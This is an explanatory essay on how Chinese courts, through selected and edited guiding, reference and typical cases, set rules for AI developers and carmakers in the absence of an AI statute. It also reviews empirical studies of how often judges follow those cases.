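# Governing AI developers through exemplary court cases rather than statutes

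## Why courts are setting rules for AI developers

Courts govern AI developers when companies treat decisions in disputes about AI products as guides to lawful conduct. An *exemplary case* is a decided case that a court system publishes to guide later cases and the public. Chinese courts choose these cases, edit them and publish them in batches. Courts in common law countries, such as the United States and England, guide later conduct through *precedent*, an earlier decision that later courts must follow or take into account. Nobody in those countries plans which disputes will reach the courts or which will matter. In both systems, companies can face a rule before any legislature has passed one.

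### One false statement, two kinds of rule

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a particular accountant has been convicted of fraud. A legislature could address this in advance, for example with a statute requiring every provider to correct a false statement about a named person within two days of a complaint or pay a set sum. Every provider, including those that have never been sued, would know its duty from the day the statute took effect. But lawmakers would have to foresee the problem, agree on the deadline, and hope that the wording still fits after chatbots have changed.

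Without such a statute, the accountant can still sue under the general law on reputation, and the court has to decide her claim. It must first settle the basis of liability. Under *fault liability*, the provider pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and the accountant normally has to prove that failure. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that China's Civil Code also contains two stricter forms, one in which the defendant has to show that it was not at fault and another in which fault is irrelevant. Both apply only where a law specifically provides for them. The court may also apply a *notice rule*, which makes a service provider liable if it fails to act promptly after someone tells it about infringing content. The judge will therefore look at what safeguards the provider had, whether the accountant complained, and how long the provider took to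 react. If her complaint sat unread for six weeks, she would win.

A second chatbot company that reads the judgment learns that six weeks was too long to take to answer a complaint, but not whether six days would be. In a common law country, its lawyers would look for the *holding*, the part of the decision that was necessary to the result and so counts as precedent. If their client had answered a similar complaint in six days, they would try *distinguishing* the earlier case, or asking the court not to follow it because the facts differ in a way that matters. Chinese lawyers compare facts in much the same way, but when the earlier case is an official example, they work from a text that judges have already edited to bring out the rule.

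Chinese courts have already heard versions of this dispute. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the country's first case on AI hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact). The Hangzhou Internet Court held that generative AI is a service rather than a product and that a platform's liability depends on fault. It added that providers should take reasonable technical measures to improve accuracy, set up ways to correct errors and tell users plainly about the limits of the output. In another case, over false information from an AI search function, the court held that hallucination did not excuse the platform from liability for defamation. Neither court needed an AI statute, and Legal 500 finds that judges in AI cases have mostly applied existing rules on copyright, reputation, tort, competition and employment.

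If a user asks an image generator for a copyrighted cartoon character and sells the result, the user infringes the copyright directly. The provider may be liable for *contributory infringement*, which means helping another person to infringe.

### The Chinese instruments

The *Supreme People's Court* (SPC) is China's highest court and issues general guidance to lower courts. This guidance takes several forms, which differ considerably in weight.

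| Instrument | What it is | Weight in later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding case | A case that the SPC's adjudication committee has approved | Courts must consult and follow it when facts and law are similar |
| Reference case | An edited case that the SPC has approved for its People's Court Case Database | Below guiding cases, above all other cases |
| Typical case | An edited case that a Chinese court publishes to show judges, firms and the public how to apply the law | No binding force |
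| Judicial interpretation | A formal general rule from the SPC on how a statute applies | Courts apply it as they would the statute |
| SPC opinions | A judicial policy document that guides courts in applying existing law | Less formal than a judicial interpretation, but influential in practice |

The Chinese verb behind "consult and follow" is sometimes translated more weakly, as "refer to". Guo Feng, a former judge, nonetheless describes guiding cases as "de facto binding" in a passage in *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases*, a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor. Reference cases are newer, since their database opened only in 2024. In *人民法院案例库若干重要问题解读*, the SPC's working group on cases (周, 司 and colleagues, 2024) explains that courts at every level should search it and take similar cases into account.

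Typical cases are the loosest category and have the longest history. The SPC's Gazette has published them since 1985, and the Gazette's cases are generally the most authoritative, but according to the Monitor no official text defines typical cases or ranks them against one another. Lawyers and company counsel read them anyway because they signal policy. Local courts also use these labels freely. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026), a South China Morning Post report, describes a ruling for a worker whose employer had told him that AI could replace him. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court said its judgment in that case should be an "exemplary case" for future rulings, but the court's own description does not place the judgment in any category in the table.

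### Where legislation stands in late 2026

China has no dedicated AI statute, though its government has been discussing one for more than three years. The State Council, the country's cabinet, said a few months after ChatGPT's release that it would work towards a draft, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The legal directory Chambers describes a later turn away from a standalone law and towards work within the existing legal framework. But the preface to the State Council's legislative work plan, published in May 2026, states that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*.

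Officials have since repeated the promise. At the end of July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that the legislative process for an AI law would speed up, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another official of the agency, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which added that the country still had no national AI statute. Three days later the standing committee of the national legislature closed its session. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no AI law.

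By mid-2026 the government had published no official draft of an AI law, but scholars had written their own. Legal 500 describes two of these drafts, neither of which has legal effect. The one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences includes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, and the one from China University of Political Science and Law has a fuller set of liability rules. Local governments are also trying out AI legislation. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the magazine 瞭望, treats these local efforts as exploratory work for a later national regime.

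The European Union legislated first. Its AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by risk, bans a few uses and puts duties on the makers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models. Even there, the accountant's claim for damages would fall mainly under other rules on liability and reputation, many of them national, so judges still have much to decide. The United States has no comparable federal statute. Zhao summarizes its approach as a mix of existing laws, state regulation and case-by-case litigation. A developer there has to follow several state legislatures and many courts at once.

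### The administrative rules beside the courts

Chinese developers are subject to written rules even without an AI statute. Legal 500 describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators issue a narrow set of rules for each technology as it spreads. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, has written most of them. Since 2022, recommendation services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file their algorithms with the regulator and undergo a security assessment. Rules issued in 2023 extended filing to generative AI services for the public and also require lawful training data, safeguards for minors and a working channel for complaints and corrections. Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated content has needed a visible label and an identifier in the file's metadata, and distribution platforms have to check for the identifier.

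Rules from March 2026 require ethics review of AI research and development, with outside experts for some high-risk projects. Rules from July 2026 cover companion chatbots that simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Providers must disclose that the companion is an AI, guard against dependency and, once they pass one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, submit a safety assessment. Enforcement has also increased. In April, the regulator began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those with missing filings or labels.

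The regulator can order the chatbot provider to repair its complaints channel and punish it for having none. If the accountant wants compensation and the provider refuses, she has to go to court, where a judge who asks whether the provider took reasonable care will look at the same complaints channel. Zhao notes more generally that the way a company handles training data, safeguards, technical records and complaints may later affect a court's finding on liability. Because a regulator will often have asked for something similar, it is hard to credit a change in a Chinese developer's behaviour to a court ruling alone.

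### The argument for examples

Zhang Jun, the president of the SPC, has given the fullest official defence of cases. Soon after taking office, he argued that judicial interpretations and other normative documents take a relatively long time to draft. When a new economic or social problem arises, he said, the courts can find a suitable case in good time, consult the relevant departments, decide it according to law and publish it. He argued that its content would be "more accessible and easier to understand", in the Monitor's translation, and would guide conduct better.

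Speed is the stronger half of this argument for AI, where disputes have arisen before a statute. Chinese courts concluded 908 cases on data ownership and transactions in 2025, 25.6 per cent more than the year before, according to Zhao, though data cases are only a rough proxy for AI disputes. The SPC can certainly publish cases in volume. It issued more than 2,600 guiding and typical cases between 2021 and 2025, or over 500 a year, on subjects from domestic violence to unpaid wages, according to 人民法院报's *让法治的力量直抵人心* (2026), an article in the court system's own newspaper. But Zhang Jun's account also describes consulting the relevant departments before a case is judged and published. A case handled this way is a planned piece of policy, and reaching agreement on it takes up some of the time that the court saves on drafting.

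Party backing matters as much as the reasoning. Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Communist Party, has said that "one case is better than a dozen documents". *More on Supreme People's Court Typical and Major Cases* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2022) gives this remark as the likely reason the court was issuing more and more typical cases, and the court's newspaper was still repeating it in late November 2026. The remark is about persuasion, and explains why a story about real people teaches the public better than a circular does. It doesn't settle whether a company's lawyers can rely on such a story as they would on a statute. A 2025 statute on legal education now requires courts to publish and explain typical cases, according to *第一批“贯彻法治宣传教育法落实普法责任制典型案例”发布* (乔, 2026).

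A dispute unrelated to AI shows how exemplary cases should work. A residents' committee in the northern city of Harbin won a lawsuit against a local office that had refused to register it because the estate shared a fire-water tank with its neighbour, and the SPC put the case in its database. 人民法院报's *一个入库案例，三千公里的司法回响* (2026) reports that a Mr Qin, some 3,000 kilometres away in Guangdong province, met almost the same refusal, found the Harbin case and took it to the housing bureau. The bureau changed its position and registered his committee in May 2026 without a lawsuit. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the story, but the mechanism is plausible. It depended on a near-perfect match of facts, however, which AI developers will seldom find because their products change every few months.

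Courts can also use cases to try out general rules. The Monitor notes that provisions from guiding cases quite often end up in legislation. In March 2026, Li Jian, a senior SPC judge, described a similar path for AI. MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026) reported that he favoured a cautious, case-by-case approach, with the court releasing representative cases and drawing rules from individual rulings. The SPC issued its opinions on AI disputes that September.

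### The worry about guesswork

The main objection is that exemplary cases leave firms unsure what the law requires. Experts in a June 2026 South China Morning Post report warned that the lack of a unified legislative framework was hampering the response to the surge of AI cases. The company that read the accountant's judgment knows how one case was decided, but not where the limit lies. The first provider was worse off because it learned what reasonable care meant by losing its case, whereas a statute would normally have applied only to conduct after it took effect.

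Rulings on copyright in AI-generated images show the difficulty. The Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright where a user had made enough creative choices through prompts and settings, while courts in Suzhou and Shanghai refused it where they found too little human contribution. Legal 500 reads these decisions as consistent because each depended on the extent of that contribution, which seems right as a matter of doctrine. But this does little to help a company tell its customers whether they will own their pictures. The company also has to judge how much weight each ruling carries, and typical cases have no official ranking.

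Statutes also leave firms guessing. If a law requires "reasonable" measures, courts still have to decide what is reasonable, and a detailed AI law would contain many such words. Some of the uncertainty may also be deliberate. A contribution to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* argues that the Chinese state tolerates uncertainty early on and often delays sweeping intervention until problems are highly visible. It argues that this permissive approach was central to the early growth of China's internet economy and sees a similar approach to generative AI today, but notes that sharp swings in regulation, such as the earlier crackdown on technology companies, can frighten investors and entrepreneurs.

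## How a Chinese judgment becomes an official example

Chinese courts concluded about 36.2 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, according to the SPC's work report of March 2026. That year the SPC issued 15 judicial interpretations, 20 guiding cases and 641 typical cases in 101 groups, Zhu reports in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*. A company that studies official examples therefore sees only a tiny, selected share of what the courts decide.

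### From judgment to guiding case

The process starts with a judgment from any court in the country. The judgment must have taken legal effect, meaning that nobody appealed in time or the appeal is over. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on Case Guidance (2010)* summarises the SPC's founding rules, which cover cases that have attracted wide public concern, involve loosely worded law, typify a common kind of dispute, or raise new or difficult questions. Most AI disputes would qualify on the last ground alone. Detailed rules from 2015 also require clear facts, correct application of the law, sufficient reasoning and "favorable legal and social effects", in the translation used by Sheppard Mullin's *Clash of Civil and Common Law*. A legally correct judgment that caused a public outcry could fail on social effects.

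A local court sends a case it considers suitable to the high court of its province, which can recommend it to the SPC. Legislators, academics and lawyers can suggest cases too. The SPC's Case Guidance Office screens the candidates, edits those it selects and submits them to the adjudication committee, a body of senior judges that decides the court's most important questions. Only the committee can approve a guiding case, as Xu explains in *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System*. The SPC then gives the case a serial number and publishes it in its Gazette, on its website and in its newspaper, usually with a few others on the same theme. No other court may use the label, although the national prosecution service publishes guiding cases of its own.

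The published text opens with a title and up to seven keywords. The *main points of adjudication* follow, a short statement of the rule that later courts should take from the case, and then the relevant statutory provisions, the facts, the outcome, the reasons and the judges' names. A judge who follows a guiding case should quote its number and main points as a reason for the decision, according to the China Guiding Cases Project (2015), a research initiative at Stanford Law School. However, the judge may not cite the case as the legal basis of the judgment. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judge must respond. China Justice Observer's *Implementing Rules of the Provisions on Case Guidance (2015)* adds that a guiding case lapses when it conflicts with a new law, administrative regulation or judicial interpretation, or when the SPC replaces it with another guiding case.

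### What the editors change

China Justice Observer's *Opinions and Sample Drafts on Compiling and Submitting Guiding Cases (2012)* shows that the 2012 format rules give editors considerable freedom. The editors normally reduce the rule to a single paragraph, shorten the facts, and go into detail only where it bears on the main points. They may also add to the court's reasons, as long as the additions do not contradict the original judgment. A company may therefore be reading arguments the trial judge never made, under a rule broader or narrower than the question the judge had to decide.

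The cuts can make a guiding case harder to apply later. Guiding Case 29 concerned a travel agency in Tianjin that had exploited a competitor's abbreviated name to attract internet searches. The main points condemn the use of such a name as a keyword in paid search rankings. But the China Guiding Cases Project found that the defendant had put the name in its website's source code, a fact the main points leave out. The project asked what a judge should do with a later defendant who used a rival's name only in source code. The two cases would look much the same on the full facts, but a judge who read only the main points could see them as different. The SPC could not add the missing fact, because the rules provided for replacing a guiding case but not for revising one.

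Something similar could easily happen with an AI case. Suppose the accountant who sued over the chatbot's false statement wins, and the SPC chooses her judgment as a guiding case. The editors might write that a provider must correct a false statement promptly after a complaint, but leave out that this provider had already ignored dozens of complaints from other people. Every chatbot company in China would then read a stricter rule than the judge applied.

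### Reference cases and typical cases

A reference case goes through more reviews than a typical case but needs fewer approvals than a guiding case. Lower courts, universities, other institutions and members of the public can all recommend one. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Update on the People's Court Case Database* describes the steps after a recommendation. Judges in the SPC division that handles the subject discuss whether the decision applied the law properly, whether its reasoning is sound and whether it has the right "value orientation". The division sends its choices to one of the court's leaders for approval. The SPC's Research Office then checks format and substance with the help of experts and gives each case a database number. The SPC can update or delete reference cases that are no longer suitable, so the database is easier to maintain than the stock of guiding cases.

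However, the editing is heavier. Susan Finder, who runs the blog, asked an informal sample of experienced judges in major cities about the database. One found the summaries too abstract, with too many facts missing, and said the editors had removed the parties' names and the case numbers, which made the original judgments hard to trace. Several said the database held too few cases in any one field for a proper comparison. It has since grown from 4,338 cases after about ten months of operation to more than 5,300 by 12 February 2026, still a small number for the whole of Chinese law. Judges may draw on a reference case in their reasoning, apparently without citing it, so a losing company may never learn that one influenced the result. Local courts nonetheless have good reason to supply cases. They announce on social media when one of their judgments enters the database, and Finder suspects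 that this counts towards their performance targets.

Nobody controls the label "typical case" in the same way. Each SPC division or office edits its own groups of cases and, for joint releases, negotiates the selection with other institutions. The SPC issued or helped to issue close to two dozen groups in the last two months of 2025, some of them with prosecutors, the financial regulator, the Women's Federation or the national trade union federation, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor. Local courts also publish typical cases, including a set of eight on AI from the Beijing Internet Court. In 2026 a Beijing Party committee office released 46 "typical cases" on technology, gathered from the city's courts, prosecutors, regulators, arbitration commission and professional associations. Their subjects include AI compliance, virtual humans and open-source software, and the collection mixes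 court judgments with regulators' penalties and examples of good legal service.

### Where the examples stand in a judge's search

Chinese judges used earlier decisions long before any of these labels existed. Xu traces the practice to the eighth century BC and notes that under the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368 to 1912) precedents were a more substantial body of law than the written codes. They also gained a reputation for letting judges get round enacted law, and the reformers of the early twentieth century, and later the People's Republic, were wary of them. When the SPC's Gazette began publishing cases in 1985, court rules still barred judges from citing earlier decisions in their judgments. The SPC changed course with the guiding case rules of 2010 and issued its first four guiding cases in December 2011. It made searches for similar cases compulsory in many disputes in 2020 and opened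 the case database in 2024. Many Chinese judges still prefer the term "prior cases" to "precedents".

The 2020 rules require judges to search for similar cases when the court's adjudication committee will discuss a case, when court leaders are supervising it, or when the law is unclear or courts have applied it inconsistently. Disputes about AI will often fall into the last category. Judges work down four tiers of cases and can stop once they find a similar one.

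| Tier | Cases to search | If a case is similar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guiding cases | The judge must consult and follow it |
| 2 | The SPC's typical cases and its own judgments | The judge may take it into account |
| 3 | Reference cases and judgments of the high court in the judge's province | The judge may take it into account |
| 4 | Judgments of other courts above the judge's own, and of the judge's own court | The judge may take it into account |

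Below the top tier, judges should look first at cases from the past three years. The provincial reference cases in the third tier are different from those in the national database, which did not exist in 2020. Cases in that database now rank directly below guiding cases.

A judgment of the Beijing Internet Court is in the fourth tier for that court's own judges, but a judge in Shenzhen has no duty to look for it, even if AI developers' lawyers have studied it closely as a typical case. Judges are also not always sure which kinds of case outrank which. Cao Yiyang (2026), in *The Evolution, Structure, and Challenges of China's Case Guidance System*, finds that this confusion is widespread and argues that inconsistent names lead to mistaken citations.

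### The drunk driver in the passenger seat

The SPC took one judgment about a driver and his car's software through the whole process in about five months. In September 2025 a man surnamed Wang switched on his car's assisted driving system after drinking. The system was Level 2, meaning it can steer and control speed but needs constant human supervision. Wang had fitted an illegal accessory, popularly called a "self-driving cheat", that made the system register a driver in control. He moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. After 20 minutes the car stopped near its destination and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police.

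The trial court had to decide whether a man who was not physically controlling the car could commit the crime of dangerous driving, as Evelyn (2026) explains in *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated*. It decided that he could, sentenced him to one month and fifteen days of criminal detention, a short form of custody, and fined him 4,000 yuan (less than 600 dollars). He was convicted in the same month as the drive, according to a timeline in Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). Wang did not appeal, so the judgment took effect and the SPC was free to select it.

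On 13 February 2026 the SPC published it as Guiding Case 271, one of five in its first batch devoted to road traffic crime. According to a People's Daily report by Wei Zhezhe, the court aimed to settle disputed points and unify the law. Under the rule given in the report, an assisted driving system cannot replace the driver, and someone who switches it on is still carrying out the driving task and remains responsible for safety. If that person also evades the system's monitoring with a privately installed accessory, he bears the "corresponding" legal responsibility as the driver, even when he is not in the driver's seat. The SPC timed the batch for the run-up to the Spring Festival and ended its announcement by appealing to people not to drink and drive over the holiday.

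English-language reports made the rule sound more sweeping. Evelyn wrote of "full criminal liability", and Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) of "full legal responsibility", where the Chinese text has "corresponding legal responsibility". The difference matters to carmakers because "full" could suggest that the driver's liability leaves none for anybody else, which the SPC did not decide.

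The rule concerns drivers, and no carmaker took part in the case. A carmaker can still learn that criminal courts will treat the person who switched on a Level 2 system as the driver, so a drunk customer cannot shift the blame for the offence to the software. It can also see that driver monitoring matters legally, because the rule specifically covers people who evade it. But the rule doesn't settle whether a monitoring system that an aftermarket gadget can fool is a defective product, whether exaggerated advertising would make the carmaker liable, or who would have had to pay if the car had killed someone. It also leaves the treatment of Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under set conditions, largely unresolved. These gaps affect many vehicles, since more than 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China have Level 2 assistance. An Economic Daily commentary of December 2026 complained that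 some manufacturers still deliberately blur the limits of Level 2 systems in their marketing.

An ordinary judgment from Chongqing may be more useful to a carmaker than the guiding case, because it shows which records and safeguards counted when a driver blamed the car. That question never came up in Wang's case. In July 2025 a man who had been drinking gave his car a destination by voice, and the system set course for the wrong city. He then fell asleep at the wheel on a motorway. The car sounded escalating alarms, vibrated the steering wheel and finally stopped in the overtaking lane. He appealed against his conviction, arguing that the navigation and warnings were defective and that the manufacturer's data was unreliable. Kankan News reported in July 2026 that the appeal court had rejected these arguments. The data showed that he had put the car into gear and switched on the driver assistance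 himself. Tests found no fault that could have made the car set off on its own, and the monitoring, alarms and automatic stop had all worked.

The SPC filled some of the gaps in September 2026 with its opinions on AI disputes. Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026) reports that these repeat the guiding case's point about drivers who evade monitoring and also cover defective vehicles, misleading advertising and access to driving data. Drivers have meanwhile continued to do what Wang did. In October a man surnamed Mao, at roughly twice the criminal limit for alcohol, slept on the back seat while his car drove five or six kilometres through a district of Hangzhou. The local court convicted him of dangerous driving on 23 November. The Hangzhou newspaper 每日商报 mentions no cheat device, so only the general part of the rule in Guiding Case 271 would cover Mao. The prosecutor argued more simply that he had started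 the car and taken it onto the road while drunk.

### What selection can distort

According to China Justice Observer's summary of his argument, Qin Zongwen, a legal scholar at Nanjing University, contrasts precedents in other countries, which arise in the ordinary course of judging, with guiding cases, which the SPC selects from above. This selection lets the SPC influence the message that guiding cases send. Both the requirement of favourable social effects and the review of value orientation can exclude a legally sound judgment whose message is unwelcome.

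The selection of typical cases often starts with a policy. Late in 2025 the SPC and the financial regulator jointly published a group of cases to promote mediation and other alternatives to trial in financial disputes. A bank could learn from these cases that both institutions wanted such disputes to end in mediation, but not how often banks that refused to mediate won. In recent years the SPC has made it a deliberate policy to publish cases jointly with regulators. One advantage for AI developers is that a joint example shows the regulator's view as well as the court's.

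A firm is most likely to go wrong by counting published examples to estimate its odds in court. Suppose providers won 17 of 20 defamation claims over chatbot errors. A court that wants providers to answer complaints faster may publish two of the three cases they lost, and a reader would conclude that providers usually lose. A court that wants to encourage the industry might publish only cases that providers won. Either selection would mislead readers about the odds, even though every published case would be accurate. Judgments that the court considers unsuitable never appear as examples. If there is no official example on a question, courts may not have decided it, they may disagree about it, or the SPC may not have liked their answers.

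The bias sometimes runs in an unexpected direction. One of the five road traffic cases of February 2026 was an acquittal. The police had held a driver responsible for an accident because he fled the scene, and the rule in Guiding Case 269 is that fleeing cannot establish criminal responsibility for an accident it did not cause or worsen. By Zhu's account, Chinese courts declared only 294 people not guilty in all of 2025, so acquittal is far more prominent in this batch than in ordinary practice. The SPC picked the case because some courts were adopting police findings directly in criminal verdicts. It often chooses examples from areas where it sees a problem, so they are a poor guide to what normally happens.

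Published cases can also become outdated. Cao Yiyang points out that the various publishers of cases have no coordinated way to withdraw them or resolve conflicts between them. An example about a chatbot that answered without searching the web could stay in circulation long after most chatbots have begun to check their answers online, and a developer would have to guess whether the court would still expect the same precautions.

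### What central selection buys

The best argument for choosing examples centrally is consistency. China has more than 3,500 courts, which put almost 11 million judgments online in 2025. Two of those courts could easily have disagreed for years about whether a man asleep in the passenger seat can be the driver. Once the SPC published Guiding Case 271, every judge had the same answer, in a paragraph short enough to quote. Firms can also partly check for selection bias by searching the online judgments to see whether an official example resembles ordinary cases.

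The road traffic case also supports Zhang Jun's argument about speed, at least compared with legislation. Guiding Case 271 became a national rule five months after the offence. In August 2024 a senior police official said that the Road Traffic Safety Law was being revised to clarify liability for autonomous vehicles, but by early September 2026 the draft had only reached public comment.

The comparison makes the guiding case look somewhat better than it is. The draft law also covers the duties of manufacturers, including what they may claim in their advertising, while the guiding case settles a narrow question about an existing crime. The case also moved quickly because Wang did not appeal and no carmaker, insurer or victim appeared in court to argue for a different rule. A copyright dispute between a large AI developer and a film studio would probably go to appeal before the SPC could consider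 it as a guiding case. The court could publish a typical case sooner, but judges would be free to disregard it. The consistency that guiding cases are meant to provide is also partly theoretical, since more than half of China's courts had never cited one by the end of 2022.

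## Whether Chinese judges follow the official examples

A carmaker or a chatbot company has reason to study an official example if it expects judges to apply the same rule. The SPC tells courts to consult and follow guiding cases, but some of the more than 3,500 courts ignore that instruction. Researchers have tested how judges respond by counting the judgments that mention a guiding case, and by searching for judgments that borrow its wording without mentioning it. The two methods produce quite different results. Both cover guiding cases about everyday matters such as traffic injuries and food labels, because the data end before the SPC issued its guiding case on assisted driving.

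### How often courts cite guiding cases

The longest-running count is an annual report by Guo Ye and Sun Mei, who edit a large commercial legal database linked to Peking University. They found only 549 cases that referred to a guiding case from 2012 to 2016. The number exceeded 1,000 a year from 2017, peaked at 2,215 in 2020 and fell to 1,704 in 2021. The cumulative total reached 11,286 in the 2023 edition (郭 and 孙 2024, *最高人民法院指导性案例2023年度司法应用报告*). Earlier editions counted about 8,700 by the end of 2021, which leaves roughly 1,300 a year for 2022 and 2023. Courts putting fewer judgments online may explain part of that fall.

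Even at their peak in 2020, references to guiding cases appeared in only about one in 13,000 of the 28.7 million cases that Chinese courts resolved. In more than half of those, the court did not name the guiding case, and the compilers counted the reference as "implicit" because the result agreed with the guiding case. By the end of 2022, only 1,607 courts had cited a guiding case at least once.

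These ratios make the system look weaker than it is, since there were only 229 guiding cases by May 2024 and most disputes raise none of the questions they cover. But the most-cited one, Guiding Case 24, concerns traffic injuries, which are a very common kind of dispute in courts all over China. A driver hit an elderly pedestrian whose osteoporosis made her fracture worse, and the rule is that a blameless victim's physical condition does not reduce the compensation. Since such disputes are so common, a shortage of matching cases cannot fully explain why judges rarely cite the guiding cases.

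### What happens when a litigant cites one

For a study published in November 2025, Xu, who teaches law at Lancaster University, searched the official judgments website for the Chinese terms for "guiding case" and "similar case search" and collected 10,105 full judgments, mostly from 2019 to 2021. He and his assistants then recorded how the court reacted in each.

Of the 4,794 judgments that mentioned guiding cases, Xu discarded 3,755, usually because the litigant had called a typical case or some other published case a guiding case, or had not said which guiding case they meant. This supports Cao's complaint that inconsistent names lead to mistaken citations. Xu then merged judgments from the same dispute or the same series of lawsuits, which left 806 cases involving guiding cases and 2,883 involving similar-case searches.

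| What the court did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Cited a guiding case on its own initiative | 173 |
| Followed a guiding case that a litigant had cited | 24 |
| Answered the litigant's citation but did not follow the case | 74 |
| Did not respond to the litigant's citation | 524 |
| Other | 11 |

Xu reports that courts failed to respond in 65 per cent of cases, but this is a share of all 806, including those in which the court itself raised the guiding case. Litigants cited a guiding case in 622 cases. Courts ignored 84 per cent of these citations and answered the other 98, including 24 in which they openly followed the guiding case. Litigants' citations therefore succeeded in this way about once in 26 cases.

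In some of the others, the guiding case may not have applied, so the judges did not necessarily defy it. Xu did not sort the citations by whether the two disputes were alike, and litigants have good reason to cite loosely. Some litigants also misunderstood what a guiding case is for. A multinational bank represented by a reputable Beijing law firm submitted one as evidence, and the SPC had to explain that evidence must establish facts about the dispute at hand. Another court confirmed that the guiding case before it was authentic, then declined to accept it as evidence.

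Still, the SPC's rules require an answer even when the citation is a poor one, and the higher courts have done little to enforce them. Of the 524 unanswered citations, 355 were in appeals and 49 in applications for retrial. The SPC itself left several unanswered. One appeal court admitted that the trial court should have replied, but called the omission a "minor defect" that did not affect the decision. When courts did answer but refused to follow the example, they usually gave only a single sentence saying that the facts were different.

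### Whether guiding cases are "de facto binding"

Hu Yunteng, who directed the SPC's research office when the court adopted the guiding case rules, argued that the cases should be binding in practice even though they are not formally law. Mark Jia made a similar claim in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2016, and much of the English-language literature has repeated it since. The theory is that a judge who ignores a guiding case risks having the judgment overturned on appeal.

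Xu rejects this on legal and factual grounds. Chinese statutes list the reasons an appeal court can overturn a judgment, and failure to follow a guiding case is not one of them. A litigant could argue that the trial court had misapplied the law, but scholars disagree about whether a guiding case counts as law. Hu himself thought such an appeal possible only if the judge had neither followed the case nor given reasons, and the result was obviously unjust. The constitution also gives higher courts the power to supervise lower ones, not to command them, and the SPC's own rules ask judges to state *whether* they have followed a guiding case.

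Xu found no appeal decision that expressly overturned a judgment because the lower court had failed to follow a guiding case. Shucheng Wang, another legal scholar, had cited two decisions as examples, and Xu reread both. In one, a dispute over an intermediary's contract, the appeal court raised the award from 3,000 to 5,000 yuan without mentioning the guiding case the claimant relied on. In the other, a taxi passenger's claim, the appeal court called the trial court's citation of Guiding Case 24 inappropriate but upheld the result.

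The nearest counterexamples come from the north-eastern province of Liaoning, where higher courts sent two cases back for a new hearing because the lower courts had not responded to a litigant's citation of a guiding case. Xu reads these rulings as enforcing only the duty to respond. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) interpret one of them more strongly in *Detecting the influence of the Chinese guiding cases*. They say the Liaoning High People's Court found in December 2021 that the dispute resembled the guiding case and that ignoring it had led the appeal court to the wrong result. If they are right, this ruling comes very close to the reversal that Xu could not find. However, both rulings involved the same high court, so they may reflect a local practice.

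On the narrower question, Xu's argument is stronger. If appeal courts were enforcing guiding cases, they probably would not have left 355 citations unanswered themselves. The 2023 edition of the annual count also supports Xu, because 郭 and 孙 discuss proposals to give guiding cases rigid force, which would be unnecessary if the cases already had it. But judges may have other reasons to follow guiding cases. In 2017 an SPC judge warned that an obvious departure from a guiding case that produced an unfair judgment could lead to discipline, as well as reversal or retrial.

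Shucheng Wang offers another explanation for the rarity of citations, attributing the weakness of guiding cases to China's lack of judicial independence. He contrasts central selection by the SPC with the decentralised case law of liberal democracies, and thinks any attempt to turn the SPC's system into a decentralised one is bound to be ineffective. Xu calls this argument ideological and too attached to the common law. He points out that Germany is a liberal democracy, yet its Federal Constitutional Court is the only source of formally binding precedent there. The German example weakens Wang's contrast but does not answer his point about independence, because the German court is itself independent. Testing Wang's explanation would require comparing Chinese courts under more and less outside pressure, which neither scholar does.

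There are also more ordinary explanations for why judges don't mention guiding cases. Chinese law schools and courts have given judges little training in using cases, and many judges are unused to reasoning from one set of facts to another. The old ban on citing earlier decisions may still have some influence, since litigants still object that China "is not a case law country". A judge with that background might agree with a guiding case but prefer not to mention it.

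### Judges who borrow without citing

Chen and colleagues tested for this silent use by searching about three million judgments from Beijing and Shanghai, dated up to September 2021, for the wording of the rules in Guiding Cases 24 and 60. Guiding Case 60 concerns food labels that advertise a valuable ingredient, such as the olive oil in a blended oil, without stating how much the product contains. The researchers used an adapted version of a program that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It looked for four-character strings shared by a rule and a judgment, extended each match for as long as the two passages remained similar enough, and kept matches of at least 30 characters.

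The program produced 488 matches for Guiding Case 24 and 103 for Guiding Case 60. Two legally trained readers checked every match without seeing its similarity score, and accepted 282 for Case 24 and 78 for Case 60 as real borrowing. The ranges below depend on whether citations are counted only in the court's reasoning or anywhere in the judgment, including a party's argument.

| Beijing and Shanghai judgments | Guiding Case 24 | Guiding Case 60 |
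|---|---|---|
| Cite the guiding case | 46 to 78 | 22 to 95 |
| Reuse its text without credit | 269 to 280 | 62 to 76 |
| Could have applied it (estimate) | 397 | 650 |

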